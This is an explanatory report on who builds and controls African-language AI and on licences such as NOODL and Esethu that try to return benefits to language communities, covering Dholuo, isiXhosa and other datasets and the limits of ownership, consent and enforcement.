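According to Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI*, Meta made the standard translation test, and Microsoft has now made one for speech, PazaBench. Microsoft released three speech recognisers with it, adapted from existing Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI models. Speakers get real tools this way, but foreign companies supply both the underlying models and the tests used to judge them, which supports Siminyu's point about the stack better than her charge that inclusion is only for show.

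### Did NLLB cost Lesan its funding?

According to O' Nascimento, Siminyu also told the Linz audience that Meta had used Lesan's benchmark for Ethiopian languages without citing it, and that Lesan lost funding because investors assumed Meta had solved the problem.

In *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for a United Nations conference, Hadgu identifies the dataset as HornMT, a free test set for five languages including Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. He accuses Meta of failing to credit it and of using evaluation data for training, which inflates a model's scores as seeing an exam in advance inflates a student's. He also objects that Meta used JW300 without a licence, though Masakhane did the same for its first models.

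The evidence that Lesan lost funding is much weaker. Hadgu and colleagues write that local organisations lose resources because of exaggerated claims, but their conclusion calls reduced investment a "potential outcome", and they name no investor and no sum. In Lifeboat Foundation's *This company is building AI for African languages*, Hadgu gives other reasons why investors ignore start-ups like his: the small market, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. Meta's publicity may well have put investors off, but Hadgu's published accounts do not show that Lesan lost a particular investment because of it. Siminyu was also close to the people involved. Amha (2022), in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Partners with Timinit's DAIR*, reports that Lesan and DAIR joined forces in August 2022.

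### Ownership without control

Meta's researchers had a case for building NLLB. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, first interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages, 12 of them African. An Igbo speaker hoped better translation would help more people write about their culture in Igbo. A Tigrinya speaker described language as a barrier to education and jobs. Many interviewees thought sharing access to their language might be a necessary trade-off for better technology, because blocking access would also block the benefits.

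Most of the 44 were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, and 17 were tech workers. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but argue that emigrants keep close ties with home and have heard more criticism of technology. That may be true, but people who already read English fluently have less to lose from bad machine translation. Siminyu's consultation had a similar weakness. It reported the opinions of people who make language tools and left the refugees and non-readers on its list for later. Neither study shows what most speakers of Igbo or Tigrinya want.

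Costa-jussà and colleagues separate access from ownership and write that ownership of the data "ultimately belongs to the speakers of these languages", citing Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence in a footnote. Yet they also collected 3.8 million Māori sentences from the web and used them to find 3.2 million sentence pairs for translation. This did not necessarily breach the licence, which covers only Te Hiku's own collection, but Meta's statement of ownership left out the licence's requirement to ask first.

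Ownership usually includes some power to exclude others, set conditions or collect payment, but the speakers in Meta's account have none of these powers. They could not have refused, and Meta has used what it learned from NLLB to improve translation on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *No Language Left Behind*. Acknowledging speakers as owners on these terms does not give them what Siminyu wants them to have, which is a share of the returns and a say over what others build.

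Meta gave something back by releasing its models, test data and code, so a developer in Kampala can adapt the Luganda model without asking anyone. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) recommends that data projects return value to communities through either released tools or community-controlled governance. For a speaker who mainly wants to read a health leaflet, Meta's tools could be worth more than a vote on a licence. They are worth less to someone who fears surveillance, because anybody can use a released model.

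### Who gains from linguistic diversity

Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, was more suspicious of the sudden interest. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute (2026) ahead of February's AI summit in India, she recalled that people had laughed advocates of African-language AI out of the room before the pandemic. She said linguistic diversity had since become fashionable because companies saw new markets ("Follow the money"). She asked whether the people who provide language data are the ones building the technology, and she shared Mhlambi's fear of surveillance, by states as well as companies.

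A product made for profit can still be useful, and Chair's own hub depends on some of the same money. It works with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft, and when the partners announced a round of grants, she welcomed the "much needed resourcing". Her criticism seems to be that the money should come with conditions. She wants African companies involved at every stage from data to product, so that people do more than collect datasets.

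Chair also discussed the possibility that a community may want no dataset at all, which Siminyu implies but rarely discusses. She had seen younger people eager to record a language because it connected them to their families, while elders said "absolutely not". She said collectors should record a community's refusal and accept it. She wanted state-recognised language councils included in these conversations and expected collectors to seek the approval of a chief or village headman, though she noted that patriarchal norms can keep women out of the work. She said she did not have the answer to who owns a language or who can give permission to collect it.

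## Licences that try to return benefits, 2024–2026

In her Linz lecture, Siminyu presented a licensing framework from the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Nairobi. It was almost certainly the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which researchers at those universities wrote for African datasets. They launched it in September 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba in Dakar, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising or developing the community.

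Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at Pretoria, led the NOODL project with Melissa Omino, whose centre had advised Masakhane on JW300. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) cite Siminyu's 2023 consultation when they argue that open licences favour users with more resources. Her work therefore contributed to the case for NOODL, though she is not one of the licence's six named authors. Meta, which she criticised in the same lecture, helped to fund Okorie and Omino's work.

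### How NOODL works

Okorie and Omino start from a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court, which held that copyright law could not treat everyone who needs books alike, because having to ask permission was a much heavier burden on people who could not read print. They argue that open licences have a similar flaw because they give a university group in Kenya and a large technology company the same permission.

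The comparison is limited because the court wanted blind readers to have more access, whereas NOODL gives African users nothing they would not have had under CC0. It helps them only if its conditions slow down richer competitors or return some benefit to them. Okorie and Omino illustrate the danger with a story about a company that builds a translation tool from African researchers' open data and sells it at a price local schools cannot afford. They base the story on conversations with developers but name no real product, so Siminyu's claim that companies will sell the data back still lacks a documented African case.

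NOODL sorts users by country. A country counts as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income, according to *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), a report by the think tank Open Future that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned. Users in developing countries pay nothing, but they must credit the dataset's creators and release any adapted version under NOODL or a compatible licence. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* (Koros and Ogonjo, 2025) adds that these users may share the data freely only within developing countries, and must check where a recipient is before sending the data anywhere else.

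Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit, such as money, access to computers, training or a joint project, before they use the data. This requirement depends on where users are, not on whether they sell anything or make a profit, so it applies to a student in Lisbon but not to a large company in Shenzhen. Tarkowski criticises the exemption for China because some of the biggest AI companies are there.

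The "Dataset Provider", the person or organisation that grants the licence, receives the benefit and decides what it should be. NOODL's drafters expect providers to consult the language community, but Tarkowski notes that the licence does not require it. A university could apparently ask for computers for its own laboratory and still comply with the licence.

Published accounts also disagree about whether African users can sell what they build. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing countries. On that reading, a start-up in Kisumu could not sell a Dholuo app there, which would defeat much of the purpose. Yet in *The NOODL license*, Omino told a conference in February 2025 that African developers would get the data on CC0 terms. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text,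 and Koros and Ogonjo take the restriction from an explanatory document, not the licence. Tarkowski is therefore probably right, but a cautious start-up would want a lawyer to confirm it.

### One dataset and three users

The licence on recordings of Dholuo, the language of the Luo people, determines what a Kenyan researcher, a Brazilian start-up and a large US company can each do with them.

| User | CC0 | Non-commercial licence | NOODL |
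|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan researcher | Any use | Research, with credit | Free use, with credit; adapted data stays under NOODL |
| Brazilian start-up | Any use, including sale | No product without a separate deal | Same terms as the researcher; accounts differ on where it may sell |
| Large US company | Any use, including sale | No product without a separate deal | Must provide a benefit before use |

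Siminyu wanted communities to have a share of the returns, a say over how their data is used and a right to opt out. Under CC0, none of the three users owes speakers a share. A non-commercial licence lets the owner of the recordings sell commercial rights to the start-up and the US company, but the owner can keep all the money. NOODL does better with the US company, which owes a benefit even if its product fails, but the Brazilian start-up owes nothing, however much it earns.

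None of the licences gives speakers much say over how their data is used. CC0 gives them none, and a non-commercial licence blocks useful products along with harmful ones. Under NOODL, the provider can decide what the US company must give in return, but not what it may build. If the company paid and then trained a system to identify callers by voice, it would not clearly have broken the licence. The researcher and the start-up could build the same system without paying.

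None of the three licences lets speakers opt out. Even NOODL's permission is irrevocable unless the user breaks the terms. A speaker who changes their mind would have to rely on data protection law or persuade the provider to remove the recording from future downloads.

*DhoNam* (2025), a Dholuo dataset from Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, contains 51 hours of speech from 59 people. It is released under NOODL but has somewhat different terms of its own. These forbid users to identify speakers or clone their voices, which gives contributors more protection than NOODL does. The terms on benefits are weaker, because the datasheet says only that users from developed countries are "encouraged" to form partnerships that bring the community things like learning apps, scholarships or jobs, whereas NOODL makes a benefit compulsory. The datasheet also forbids anyone to re-share the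 dataset, although NOODL allows sharing within developing countries. Because the two sets of terms conflict, a company accused of a breach could reasonably question which set applied.

### Esethu and the money for new recordings

Lelapa AI, a South African company, took a different approach with its Esethu licence. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu et al., 2025) describes a ten-hour isiXhosa speech dataset, recorded by eight people paid to read articles from a government magazine. Researchers can use it under a non-commercial licence. Companies need a separate agreement and have to pay a fee, which Lelapa and its partner waive for African businesses.

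A business qualifies as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country or, if it operates elsewhere, if its largest shareholders are African. This test is clearer than NOODL's and treats Chinese and American companies alike. But a foreign-owned company registered and headquartered in Nairobi could still pay nothing.

Under clause 5.1 of the commercial agreement, all proceeds go to one of the two parties, and under clause 5.2 that party may spend them only on producing more isiXhosa data or, if both parties agree, data in another African language. This is firmer than NOODL's open-ended benefit because a court could check whether that party had spent the money on recordings. It also defines the community's interest narrowly. Speakers gain if they get paid recording work or use the resulting tools, but they cannot choose to spend the money on something else, such as a school.

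Rajab and colleagues project that reinvestment could expand the dataset from ten hours of speech to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions do not support this. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% each quarter, which adds up to about 16% of that cost over the year. At the same cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours.

Training an existing Meta speech recogniser on the recordings cut its word error rate from 35.6% to 31%, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

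### Results so far

The Dholuo dataset came from the pilot in which Mozilla's Common Voice tried alternatives to CC0. Maseno University, which ran the pilot in Kenya, explained that communities with a history of exploitation may see little reason to give their data to foreign corporations for no economic return. Community representatives attended workshops on intellectual property and helped choose NOODL.

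This went further than asking contributors to tick a consent box, but it involved only 59 of the four to five million people who speak Dholuo. Nearly half of them were under 30 and none was 60 or older. The people Chenai Chair had seen refuse were elders, so the participants' opinions may not be typical.

At least two datasets use the NOODL licence, although Tarkowski describes it as having only one. Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) describe the other in *Mafoko*. They gathered 25,189 entries from glossaries that South African government bodies and universities had published, often as PDFs that software could not easily read. When they added some of the terms to prompts asking GPT-4o mini to translate school mathematics from English into Tshivenda, its BLEU score rose from 7.3 to 13.3, though the test had only 20 sentence pairs.

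Mafoko also shows how hard it can be to identify who deserves the benefit. Marivate's team writes that later use must return value to the "originators", which could mean the public employees and academics who wrote the terminology, the team that collected and cleaned it, or the millions of people who speak the languages.

There is no record of an outside company paying a language community under NOODL or Esethu. Tarkowski's review mentions no payment, and neither do the papers on Esethu and Mafoko. The isiXhosa speakers received wages for making the dataset, not a share of any later income. A similar Nigerian project, NaijaVoices, offers more than 1,800 hours of speech free for research. *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* describes commercial agreements that direct support to language communities, but gives no amounts. Nobody has yet shown that the licences can raise money, though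 it is early to call any of these efforts a failure, since the Dholuo dataset appeared only in December 2025.

### Competition from open datasets

A company that dislikes NOODL's terms can use a different Dholuo speech dataset. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours under CC0, on the same website as the NOODL dataset. Volunteers had checked only 30 of those hours, so the smaller NOODL dataset may be better, but probably not by enough to make a large company negotiate.

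Much larger collections are also appearing. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of recordings in five Kenyan languages, including Dholuo, from 4,777 speakers. It is probably the Kenyan part of African Next Voices, a project in several countries that releases its recordings openly. Open release may help the recordings reach more people, but the project's builders give up the chance to ask richer users for something in return.

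Google's WAXAL is an openly released speech dataset. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report in *WAXAL* that it contains more than 14,100 hours of speech for recognition systems, plus studio recordings for synthetic voices, in 27 African languages altogether. They also report that African universities and companies led the collection and "retained full ownership" of the data. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* also promises them ownership and lists Dholuo among the languages.

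The data belongs to the organisations that collected the speech, not to the people who spoke. According to *WaxalNet* (2026), it is under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit, which would leave the owners with nothing to charge for. But van Gassen found that the dataset's Hugging Face page contradicts that licence. A start-up would need to resolve the discrepancy before building a product.

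### What a licence can and cannot do

Omino explained at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 why promises of this kind can leave speakers out. In the session captions, IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes* (2025), she distinguishes the language community, which has preserved a language through a difficult history, from the data community, the developers who turn it into datasets. She wanted benefits to reach the language community, and said the people she had consulted would rather have something lasting that everyone could use than royalties.

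She also said that "ownership and consent are two completely different things". Consent lets a person agree to a project that someone else has designed. For Omino, ownership means that the community is consulted before individuals are, can veto harmful applications and can take its data back. NOODL gives communities none of these powers, and because its permission is irrevocable, they cannot take data back from users who keep to the terms. Omino had already called the licence only "part of" the solution.

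Copyright law explains some of the gap. As Omino told the February conference, whoever makes a recording owns the copyright in it, so the speakers usually have nothing to license. Contributors can use the "split sheet" offered with NOODL to agree at the start what share of the work each has done. This could support a contract to divide payments among them, but a Dholuo speaker who never took part would not benefit. A community organisation could instead make the recordings itself, or have the copyright transferred to it, if it had the money and the funder agreed.

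Enforcement is harder still. Okorie and Omino accept that a provider may be unable to trace misuse once a dataset is public, and a company that ignores licences when it scrapes the web will ignore NOODL too. Even if a provider in Kisumu caught an American company misusing its data, it might have to sue in the United States, where the company could argue that training a model is fair use and needs no licence. Providers can strengthen their position by making users identify themselves and accept a contract before downloading, but the contract does not bind someone who gets the data from a third party. Okorie and Omino want governments to set a standard for all AI developers, which would not depend on small providers being able to sue.

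Conditions may also drive away users the community would like to have. A researcher in a high-income country has to contact the provider and agree on a benefit, even for a small unfunded study. Tarkowski defends this inconvenience because it forces users to deal with people they would otherwise treat as an anonymous source of data. Restrictions can also lead to more sharing. Rajab and colleagues mention a Namibian project that translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshindonga but withheld them because it had no suitable African licence.

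However, every new licence makes datasets harder to combine. Van Gassen points out that even data under two common Creative Commons licences, one requiring adaptations to carry the same licence and the other forbidding commercial use, cannot be combined in a single published dataset. Marivate's team had this problem with a robotics glossary, which they had to release separately because its licence terms were incompatible with NOODL.

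Both NOODL and Esethu are based on the assumption that the exploiter is foreign. Deshni Govender, who works on a German-funded AI programme in South Africa, told the forum that extraction also happens within African countries under the guise of open collaboration. A Kenyan phone company could use NOODL data to build the voiceprint system that some Common Voice contributors feared, without owing the speakers anything. Govender suggested learning from the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources such as plants. National laws based on a similar agreement for languages could bind African companies as well as foreign ones.

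Elikplim Sabblah, who works for the same programme in Ghana, drew the opposite conclusion from common ownership. He argued that nobody owns a proverb, so data and models should be open to all. But people can share something freely among themselves without letting every outsider sell it. Omino responded to this kind of objection by saying that she wanted to make the exchange fair, not to close off data.

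Funders may decide which licence a dataset uses before any community does. Omino said that many require CC0, which prevents dataset builders from choosing NOODL. Creative Commons, which has worked with major funders to standardise such requirements, acknowledged in February 2026 that its licences cannot prevent extractive reuse. The organisation made the statement after discussions with Okorie, Marivate and Omino, who sits on its board. It also asked whether it should use its influence to support alternatives such as NOODL, but did not commit to doing so.
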